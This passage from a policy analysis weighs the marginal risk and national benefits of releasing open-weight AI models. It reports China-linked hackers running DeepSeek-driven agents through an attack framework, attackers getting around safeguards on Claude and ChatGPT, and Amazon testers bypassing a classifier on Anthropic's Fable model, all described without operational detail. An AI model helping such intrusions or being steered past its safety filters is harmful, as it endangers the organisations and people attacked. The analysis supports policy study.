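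CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told reporters that about 140 of the targets had been compromised, but according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), this figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that a break-in had succeeded. The article describes the campaign as still active.

The agents made the group faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typically types up to 40 commands an hour during an attack, while these agents could send more than 1,500. The agents also tried several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike's researchers, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, thought this probably let one operator attack more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than would be feasible by hand.

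None of this proves that DeepSeek's model made the attacks possible. The techniques were familiar, and a human operator gave the agent instructions in Chinese at important points. In one attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server, containing security keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used them to read people's email. A skilled spy with the same file could probably have done the same, though more slowly.

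The group could also have used another model. It ran its agents through ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a model hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* points out. Some of the added speed therefore comes from ARTEX, and another capable model might have supplied much of the rest. (ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, much as model weights do.)

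The press coverage also does not make clear whether the group ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek through an online service. The difference matters for policy because the operator of an online service could have monitored the attackers and cut them off, so the failure would have been weak supervision. Nobody could have done either if the attackers ran the weights on their own machines.

In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well, has weak safeguards and is cheap to run. TeamT5's chief analyst said that hackers also want Western models, but that getting around those models' safeguards takes much more effort. Hackers sometimes succeed. One group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and a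 firm that sells hacking software got help from ChatGPT with a program to decrypt stolen messages.

This suggests that a model with weak safeguards adds some danger compared with closed models, because it saves attackers time and trouble. It may also save them money. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that 100 million tokens in a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vapor Panda's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during one break-in, which at those prices would cost very roughly $1,200 with the Claude model and $17 with DeepSeek's. A state intelligence service can afford either, but the difference could matter to a small criminal group that attacks hundreds of targets and expects most attempts to fail.

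TeamT5 also reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. That comparison can't show that AI caused the increase, because the groups may also have hired more people or gained better tools besides AI. To show what the open-weight models contributed, researchers would need to compare similar groups that used different models, or see what happened when a group lost access to one. Even a large effect wouldn't by itself justify blocking the next release, because Vapor Panda already has a model that works well enough and would keep it if DeepSeek never published another.

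### What defenders gain and lose

So far the example includes only the harm a release adds. If the new model also helped defenders prevent 15 break-ins a year, the total would fall from 160 to 145, below the 150 expected without the release. A fair estimate of marginal risk has to include the harm a release prevents.

The best-known example is Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate its July 2026 break-in. The closed models that had blocked the work included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The case shows that an open-weight model can help in an emergency, but not that defenders need one. A closed model without the extra safeguards, offered to vetted security teams, could have done the same work. Teams have to be vetted before the emergency, though, and a small hospital or school may never think to apply.

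Open weights have other advantages for defenders. NTIA notes that a company can analyse sensitive records on its own computers without sending them to the model's developer, and can adapt the model to its own systems. Defenders also need realistic practice against the kinds of tools their attackers use. The companies that urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. However, NTIA noted in 2024 that many developers do their most effective cyber defence work internally.

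The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers or defenders can act faster. Attackers need to find one way in, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get every affected organisation to install it. If defenders get the strongest models first, they can do some of this work before attackers have the same tools. For this reason, UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, although it lasts only months. Kapoor and colleagues likewise based their low estimate of cyber risk on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. A developer that publishes its strongest model at once removes defenders' head start, so the argument from defence supports delayed publication more than immediate publication.

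The argument is also weaker in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and update millions of machines within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

Developers of closed models can also see what users are doing, which helps defenders. Anthropic, for example, caught people using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. A banned user may switch to a downloaded model and continue the project, but the authorities now know that the person exists, which may be more useful than the model's refusals.

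Estimates of marginal risk depend on evidence of misuse, which is harder to collect for open models. A developer can search its records for misuse of a closed model, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a private machine. CrowdStrike learned about the Vapor Panda campaign by recovering transcripts, which investigators usually can't count on doing. If governments demand documented harm before they restrict open weights, they will tend to underestimate the risk, because much of the harm will leave no sign of which model was involved.

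Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, one of the companies that signed the July letter, sells chips that run open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign and sells access to closed models. The letter also claimed that open weights increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Some evidence supports each position, but the net effect is unknown because nobody has measured how many attacks open-weight models prevent.

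### When small additions mount up

Suppose the country in the example forbids any release that adds more than 15 break-ins a year. The new model adds 10, so the government allows it, and the expected number rises from 150 to 160. The government also allows the next developer's model, which adds another 10, because analysts now compare it with a baseline of 160. After six such releases, the country expects 210 break-ins a year. The total increase of 60 is four times the limit for a single release, but the government never decided whether that total was acceptable.

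The hacking results show something similar. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the simulated network attack on average, and within weeks Kimi K3 reached step 17. An official who compared each new model only with the last might never see a jump large enough to justify refusal. Small gains in test scores can also greatly increase harm. A model that improves from completing 31 steps to completing all 32, for example, no longer needs a skilled person to finish the attack.

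The problem gets worse when developers release similar models at about the same time. If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, and the releases together add 10 break-ins, each company can still say that its own release made no difference because the other model was available anyway. NTIA rejected this defence in 2024, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

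A government could instead compare the harm after each release with the level on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, and stop allowing releases once the total increase reaches a limit. This lets it track how the harm accumulates, but it can lead to refusals that prevent little or nothing. Suppose foreign developers' models caused the first 50 extra break-ins, and a domestic company wants to publish a model that would add 10 more. Refusing that company prevents 10 at most, and perhaps none if a foreign rival is about to publish something similar. The refusal would also penalize the company for harm that it did not cause and that its government could not prevent.

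A government can use marginal risk to judge what it would achieve by refusing one release. It can use the accumulated total to judge how much it needs to spend on defence, and whether to seek an agreement with other states whose developers are adding to the same total. If a government can influence only its own companies, each refusal will often achieve little, even while the total becomes unacceptable.

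Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework covers only known dangers and leaves out forms of misuse that nobody has thought of. They also acknowledged that it omits the benefits of releasing a model and the drawbacks of withholding it. A government can't decide whether to accept 10 more break-ins a year until it knows what it would lose by preventing them.

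## What a country gains or loses by releasing its models

Withholding a model can make a country less competitive, but competitiveness covers at least five things. Publishing a model's weights can improve some of them and damage others.

The most obvious thing at stake when a country releases its models is its best developers' lead over foreign ones. Those developers also need revenue to pay for the chips and staff that keep them ahead. Other businesses, hospitals and universities want AI that is cheap and easy to adapt, whoever makes it. The country may gain income and influence when foreigners build on its models. Its armed forces want better AI than their opponents have.

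| Part of competitiveness | What publishing weights can add | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' lead | Outsiders improve the model, and its developer can use their work | Rivals can copy the model and study its design |
| Developers' revenue | Customers for hosting, adaptation and support | Other companies can sell access to the same model |
| AI for the rest of the economy | Lower prices, private use and easier adaptation | Less money to train the next model |
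| Foreign adoption and standards | Foreign developers build on the model | The developer can't charge or control most users |
| Military advantage | The armed forces can run and adapt the model without relying on one supplier | Opponents get the same model |

### Cheap AI, foreign users and armies

Published weights lower prices because any company with servers can run the model and sell access to it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy proposal, explains that competition among these companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that an open-weight model can run inside a car or a rescue drone, where even a brief delay in reaching a data centre may be too long.

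But an American business can get these benefits from a Chinese model too. They are a good reason to let people use open-weight models, but a reason to publish domestic ones only if no foreign model is as good or relying on a foreign model is risky.

Foreign adoption is easier to count than to value. The Manhattan Institute cites figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Developers have also built many new versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, but estimates of the number differ. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, counted more than 100,000 in March. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gave more than 200,000 in August, but the Manhattan Institute's figure two months later was only 151,448, so the three figures can't all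 measure the same thing.

The Just Security article predicts that the country whose models others build on will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over standards and security, though it concedes that downloads don't automatically lead to products or revenue. Permissive licences are another difficulty for this argument. Among open-weight models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry licences that let almost anyone use, change and sell them, compared with 29% of American ones. A developer can't charge those users or tell them what to do, so any income or influence has to come indirectly, for instance because users also buy hosting from the developer or because chipmakers design their products around its models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, another chapter of the agency's 2024 report, suggested that influence might also come from countries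 using American open models instead of building their own, which would help the United States set international norms.

The military case for open weights is mostly about dependence on suppliers. An AI system that an army uses for years needs adjusting as conditions change, and with a closed model only the developer can adjust the weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published in 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this with aircraft maintenance. The US Army once turned down a lower bid for a new aircraft and chose a company that offered full access to the technical data needed for repairs. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked for an estimate of the savings.

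However, an army could buy a private copy of a model's weights without the model being public. CSIS doubts that the developers of closed models would let competing contractors modify such a copy. Publishing the weights would let those contractors modify the model, but it would also give every other army the same model.

### Why leaders sell access and followers publish

A company with the best model can charge a high price for access. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* points out that investors value Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at a combined trillions of dollars because they assume customers will pay for capability. If one of these companies published its best model, other hosts could sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it. The leading American developers don't publish even their older models, and the Manhattan Institute attributes this partly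 to fear of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival with the weights could produce as many outputs as it liked, and the developer couldn't stop it by blocking its account.

A company that is behind loses less revenue by publishing its model, because fewer customers will pay a premium for it. Publication may also attract users who would never have paid to try the model, and it can hurt the leader by giving customers a free alternative. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists this among five explanations for Chinese releases, along with low training costs and the pursuit of prestige and influence.

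A shortage of chips makes publishing a model even more attractive. Serving a popular model worldwide takes huge numbers of chips, and American export controls limit how many advanced ones Chinese companies can buy. When a company publishes the weights, users run the model on their own hardware. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the Chinese government's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its lack of computing power. They say this support also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Luong adds that wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users.

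These motives can change. A follower that catches up has revenue to protect, and may have capabilities that it doesn't want foreign armies or criminals to use. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times) reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting overseas access to models at meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to keep basic models free, review the most advanced ones before release and allow the most sensitive to be used only within China. An American policy that assumes a permanent supply of strong, free Chinese models could therefore be wrong within a few years.

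### What published weights give a rival

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow China's development of military AI. A rival that downloads published weights gets a trained model without needing the chips to train it. NTIA warned of this in 2024, noting that the rival could spend the money it saved on other things, learn from the model's design, and adapt the model for military or intelligence work without the developer finding out. According to a comment sent to NTIA, leading Chinese developers had already used the design and training methods of Meta's Llama models to train their own, with similar performance.

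Publishing a model's weights only partly weakens chip controls, because a rival country still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies or train something better. NTIA admitted that nobody knew how much open models contributed to foreign military research.

In 2024, many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Chinese developers didn't depend on them for long. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* gives the example of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. By September 2026, most capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A new American open-weight model no better than China's Kimi K3 would give the Chinese army little that it can't get at home, but the weights of the best closed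 American model would give it much more.

Keeping weights closed doesn't stop copying altogether, because a rival can distil a model through its public service. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* documents that some of the Chinese research on distillation comes from people affiliated with the army.

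A rival gains less from distilling a model than from having its weights. Kyle Chan testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories had made innovations of their own.

### How soon a comparable model appears

Withholding a model achieves less if users can switch to a comparable foreign one, a response known as substitution. The usual evidence for how soon they could switch is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

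Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by about four months. It used an index that combines scores from many tests of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. The standard for catching up was lenient: Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model only had to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

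When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The lag may be even longer than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the index omits them. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes the index for relying on simple, standard test setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

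UK AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model can stall in one by losing track of a long plan as well as by failing to hack the next machine.

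Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models at hacking, and the gap had since narrowed. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen, and UK AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the institute's own hacking index.

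These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they don't directly compare China with the United States. They also leave out any strong model that a Chinese company hasn't released.

They also describe the past. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A government deciding about a new model needs the second figure, which is a forecast. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, told The Washington Post in July that a Chinese open-weight model would equal Mythos by the end of 2026 (*As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*). Even if he is right, that model could arrive eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a longer lag than any measured for hacking in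 2026.

How long users would wait for a substitute also depends on which model the government withholds. A substitute already exists for an American model about as good as Kimi K3, but there may be none for months if the government withholds the weights of the country's best closed model.

### A simple release decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may publish a model's weights. Four quantities matter:

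- *g* is what the country gains from release, after subtracting any revenue or military advantage that it gives up.
- *h* is the harm within the country if anyone can use a model of this kind.
- *s* is the probability that a comparable foreign model appears anyway.
- *L* is the loss if the country's users come to depend on that foreign model.

If the government allows release, the country gains *g* but suffers harm *h* from criminals who use the model, for a net result of *g − h*. If it withholds the model and no comparable foreign model appears, nothing changes. If one does appear, which has probability *s*, criminals use that model instead, so the country still suffers *h* and also loses *L*. The expected result of withholding is therefore *−s(h + L)*.

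Withholding is better when *−s(h + L)* is greater than *g − h*. Rearranging gives:

*h(1 − s) > g + sL*

The left side is the release's marginal risk, which is the harm that withholding the model prevents on average. The right side is the loss from withholding it, which is the gain the country gives up plus the expected loss from dependence.

For example, if *h* = 10, *g* = 3 and *L* = 4, release gives 3 − 10 = −7 whatever foreign developers do, while withholding gives −14*s*. The values of *h*, *g* and *L* are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

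| Probability of a comparable foreign model (*s*) | Result of release | Result of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 | Withhold |
| 0.25 | −7 | −3.5 | Withhold |
| 0.5 | −7 | −7 | Equal |
| 0.75 | −7 | −10.5 | Release |
| 1 | −7 | −14 | Release |

Releasing the model becomes the better choice when *s* rises above 0.5. In general, the threshold is *(h − g)/(h + L)*. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, with the other numbers unchanged, the government should withhold the model unless a foreign equivalent was more than 93% likely. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway is therefore much weaker for a model that could help cause a catastrophe than for one that helps with scams. If the gain is larger than the harm, release is better no matter how unlikely a foreign equivalent is.

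The formula also helps explain why leaders and followers choose differently. A country whose best closed model earns a lot of money would lose much of that income by publishing the weights, so its *g* could be negative. In the example, if *g* falls below −4, withholding is better even when a foreign equivalent is certain. A follower with little revenue to lose is more likely to have a positive *g*.

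A lag in months can be converted into something like a probability. Suppose the model matters for one year before better ones replace it, and harm and dependence build up evenly over that year. If a foreign equivalent is certain to appear after four months, it is available for eight months out of twelve, which has the same effect as *s* = 0.67, so release is better. If it is certain to appear after seven months, it is available for only five, which is equivalent to *s* = 0.42, so withholding is better. The ends of UK AISI's range would lead to opposite decisions even if the lag could be forecast perfectly and everyone agreed on the other numbers.

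### Testing the assumptions

The example depends on several simplifications. Changing them one at a time moves the point at which release becomes the better choice.

| Change to the example | Release is better when *s* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Delay lets defenders prevent 30% of the later harm | 0.64 |
| Publication also helps a rival, at a cost of 2 | 0.64 |
| Half the loss from dependence happens even after release | 0.58 |
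| The government counts another 20 of harm abroad | 0.79 |
| The loss from dependence is 8 instead of 4 | 0.39 |

**Delay can reduce the harm.** The basic formula treats a foreign model that arrives next year as if it arrived today, so it leaves out the time defenders gain. The value of that time depends on how fast they work. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release says that a gang of extortionists can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A delay of a few months does little for an organisation that takes longer than that to install a fix.

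**Domestic release may speed up the foreign model's development.** The formula treats *s* as independent of a government's decisions, but those decisions can change it. Foreign developers can build on published weights, as they did with Llama, and can distil a model available only through an app. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, a closed American release helped produce the open-weight Chinese model that people now cite as a reason to publish American weights. Restrictions could also raise *s*, because a foreign developer has more reason to publish when users have no domestic alternative.

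**Release may not prevent dependence.** Users could still prefer the foreign model because it is cheaper or better. *L*, the loss to a country when its businesses use foreign models, is also a guess, and the choice to release depends heavily on it. A country that loses little should be readier to withhold its own models, while one that fears spying or a sudden loss of access should be readier to release them.

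Much of the harm from published weights may fall on countries that had no say in the decision. A government that ignores this harm will release models more often than is best for the world. Hedlin makes the opposite argument, that if the United States leaves the open-weight market, Chinese models that are more dangerous will spread everywhere. That is plausible for ordinary users. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI study in which OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was at least as good as every DeepSeek model at resisting attackers who tried to hijack it. But a safer American model does less to prevent harm by criminals, who can still download a Chinese model if they want one without safeguards.

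**The government can wait and then match the foreign release.** In the basic example, a government that withholds its model never allows its release. It could instead allow release as soon as a comparable foreign model appears. The foreign model then causes the harm of 10 anyway, but the country still gains 3 and avoids the loss from dependence. If users switch back at once, waiting gives −7*s*, which is better than immediate release whenever *s* is below 1. If half the gain is lost and half the dependence remains, waiting gives −10.5*s* and is better only when *s* is below 0.67. The case for publishing first therefore depends heavily on whether users who adopt a foreign model will come back. Businesses that use a model through an API can often switch quickly, but those that have fine-tuned a model or built it into their products will find it harder.

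**Developers have options between publishing a model and withholding it.** A company can keep the weights closed and offer the model to the public through an app or API. Suppose this brings a gain of 2 and causes harm of only 3, because the developer can monitor users. If a foreign open-weight model then appears, the total harm rises to 10 and the country suffers half the loss from dependence. With these invented numbers, the closed service is the best of the three choices when *s* is between 0.2 and 0.67. A developer can also publish after a short delay, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

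### When companies' interests differ from the country's

A company deciding whether to publish a model compares its own gains and losses, which can differ greatly from *g* and *h*. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* notes that open-weight models broaden the market for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Restrictions on those models could protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue even if they made nobody safer. These commercial interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but a government shouldn't count a company's losses as the country's without checking where the money would go instead. If free models cut a developer's income by a billion dollars because its customers pay less, most of that money stays in the economy when the customers are domestic. The country loses more if the customers are foreign, or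 if the developer would have spent the money on staying ahead.

Open-weight developers also receive only part of the benefit they create and pay for only part of the harm. A hospital that saves money by using a free model doesn't share the savings with the developer, and a person scammed with the help of one usually can't recover the loss from the developer. Without government intervention, companies may therefore release some models that harm the country on balance and fail to build others that would have helped it.

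The lack of income already affects investment. Hedlin says some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free, and Brookings finds that venture capitalists have invested far less in open-weight companies than in OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute would instead protect the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable models regularly after independent risk evaluations. Under either plan, officials would need their own estimates of the gain and the harm, because the companies that know most about the models have a financial interest in the answer.

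## American and Chinese controls on their own models

In 2026 the United States cut off access to two of the strongest American models, and China drafted licensing rules for Chinese models, although people who oppose restrictions on AI developers often argue that rival states will not restrict theirs. If they are right, a government that acts alone weakens its own companies and prevents little harm.

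According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls in January 2025 on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally removed the rule only in November 2026 and said nobody had ever enforced it.

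### The June order against Anthropic

The executive order of 2 June 2026 let developers choose whether the government tested their models before release. On 12 June, however, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, probably because online providers rarely know their users' nationality.

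Fable and Mythos come from the same base model. Anthropic offered Mythos only to vetted organisations and sold Fable to the public. It trained Fable to refuse offensive hacking and placed a classifier in front of the model to cut the connection if a request looked malicious.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders against the order. He told Hendrix that the dispute began with tests by Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and shares responsibility for securing them. Amazon's testers found ways past Fable's classifier and got the model to find individual software flaws and write short pieces of code showing that a flaw could be exploited. They did not get it to do what Mythos does best, which is to search a huge body of code for hours, find many flaws and turn them into complete attacks.

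Anthropic had never promised that Fable would refuse all security work. A model that writes software has to recognise flaws to avoid creating them. Stamos therefore thought that Amazon's result was part of a reasonable discussion about what a filter should block, and that officials had misread it as an emergency.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Stamos understood that the department had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency, and he thought the act gave it very weak support. The digital rights group EFF attributes the controls to an executive order. Both accounts could be right if the department was using powers a president had delegated to it. But the executive order of 2 June made its tests voluntary, so it would be an odd basis for a compulsory shutdown.

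Both models were still off on the evening of 16 June. The department had revoked its order by 6 July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a Shenzhen government trade office (深圳市商务发展促进中心), so the order stood for at most 24 days. Stamos, who believed that Anthropic had already made small changes to the classifier, had advised officials to call that a victory and lift the restrictions. The timing doesn't show whether officials took his advice and accepted a minor repair or decided that Amazon's findings had never justified the order, which would mean they had shut down two models by mistake.

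### What the order prevented and what it cost

The order could prevent harm only if criminals and spies had no access to an equally good model. Stamos said that Anthropic's older Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some Chinese models could already do everything Amazon had got Fable to do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did such work without users having to bypass a classifier. On 16 June, while Fable was unavailable, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use them. Stamos predicted that GLM-5.2 would manage the same tasks, although nobody had yet tested its hacking ability. UK AISI's later results on short hacking tasks make his prediction plausible.

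In the release decision described earlier, *s* is the probability that a comparable foreign model appears anyway. For the tasks Amazon tested, *s* was close to 1, so withholding Fable prevented almost nothing.

What Mythos could do provides a better case for the order. EFF reports that the administration feared people would use such models to find and exploit software flaws. No open-weight model could then match Mythos at writing complete attacks. Fable had the same base as Mythos, and Amazon had got past one of Fable's two protective layers within about a week of its release. Officials could reasonably have worried that somebody would soon get past the other. Because *s* was much lower for writing complete attacks, and a developer can switch a hosted model off and on again, a short interruption for further tests might have been justified.

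This argument supports a pause with a stated purpose and a way to end it. According to Stamos, Anthropic didn't know what it had to do to get its models back, because the government had no written standard. He contrasted this with aviation, where a manufacturer knows why the regulator grounded its aircraft and what it has to fix.

The immediate disruption was limited because few companies had had time to build Fable into important systems. Stamos said that a sudden loss of Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world, since most businesses can't switch to another model automatically and haven't tested how their software would behave with one. But security teams lost a tool they were beginning to use for defence. EFF and the signatories of the open letter argued that this left defenders weaker against attackers whose models were nearly as good.

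The order may do longer-lasting harm through lost trust. Niels Provos, a security engineer formerly at Google, argued that companies would now want an open-weight model as a backup, especially outside the United States. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the order may have encouraged a switch to foreign models, which opponents of restricting American models usually warn about. Provos made his prediction within days of the order, though, and it doesn't show how many companies changed supplier.

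Critics also disputed the government's motives. Stamos suggested that officials had either overreacted to a technical finding they didn't fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a company out of political favour. EFF doesn't endorse either explanation outright, but it places the order in a series of actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's blacklisting, which a court had temporarily blocked. EFF filed court briefs on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon case, so it isn't a neutral observer. If the order was retaliation, it offers little evidence of whether the United States would restrict a developer for safety reasons.

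EFF also argues that restrictions of this kind threaten free speech. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software, and courts accepted that software can be protected speech. Those cases concerned people who wanted to publish their code, so they seem more relevant to a ban on publishing weights than to an order about access to a model on a company's servers. A government might therefore find restrictions on open-weight models harder to defend in court than restrictions on access to hosted ones.

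Whatever its motive, the government stopped a leading American company from selling its newest model while a Chinese competitor was publishing one for free. So a state can restrict its own companies even during a technological race. But the order lasted less than a month, and the government's next measure was much milder.

### The August framework

In August the White House settled on a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers can voluntarily submit closed models, which the government examines under agreed security terms. The White House did not plan to publish the framework's text. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. Companies had seen from the June order how a dispute could hurt them, so the reviews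 may not be entirely voluntary.

The framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release, when no government could recall the weights. A review could change what happens to an open-weight model only before publication, but the framework provides for pre-release reviews only of closed models, which their developers can still patch or withdraw later.

One reasonable explanation for this choice is that the most capable American models in mid-2026 were closed, so a review of closed models covered the ones most likely to add new dangers. That will stop being true if an open-weight model reaches the level that made officials want a review. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave Axios a different explanation, that the administration seemed to fear a few companies dominating closed AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

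Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-weight developers. The review alone probably has a small effect. A review lasting the full 30 days mentioned in the June order would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead that UK AISI measured in hacking. A longer or less predictable review would have a larger effect. Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review, and officials were separately discussing limits on the use of Chinese models.

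### Why Beijing had tolerated open releases

China's government could have stopped its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from the continued releases that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may also be undecided. Webster sees an unresolved tension in a speech on 17 July 2026 in which President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security and better measures against loss of control.

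China had benefited considerably from its open-weight models. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the leaders than many people, probably including Chinese officials, had thought. Companies abroad began building on Chinese models, and some may later buy Chinese cloud services. Publicity helped start-ups attract investors and staff. Cheap open-weight models also put pressure on American companies to cut their prices. Webster suggests Beijing may welcome this as a response to American chip controls.

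Webster considers two dangers that might change officials' minds. One is that dissidents could use an open-weight model to organise against the Communist Party. He thinks this is unlikely to cause a crackdown, because people in China must verify their identity to use the main online platforms, the state watches those platforms closely, and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. The other is that somebody could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese computer systems. Webster thinks this could change officials' minds, but as of August it evidently hadn't.

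By then officials, led by the Ministry of Commerce, had been talking with Chinese companies since June about limits on foreign access, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

### What China proposes to ban or license

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft addition to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk, the government has in recent years used the catalogue mostly for fields that China dominates, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among the AI entries.

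Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by another law firm, describes what they cover:

| Subject | Proposed ban on export | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as services after training on "important data", and the core technology of models that cross any of three thresholds |
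| Hacking | Technology that generates and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted searches for software flaws, above set benchmarks |
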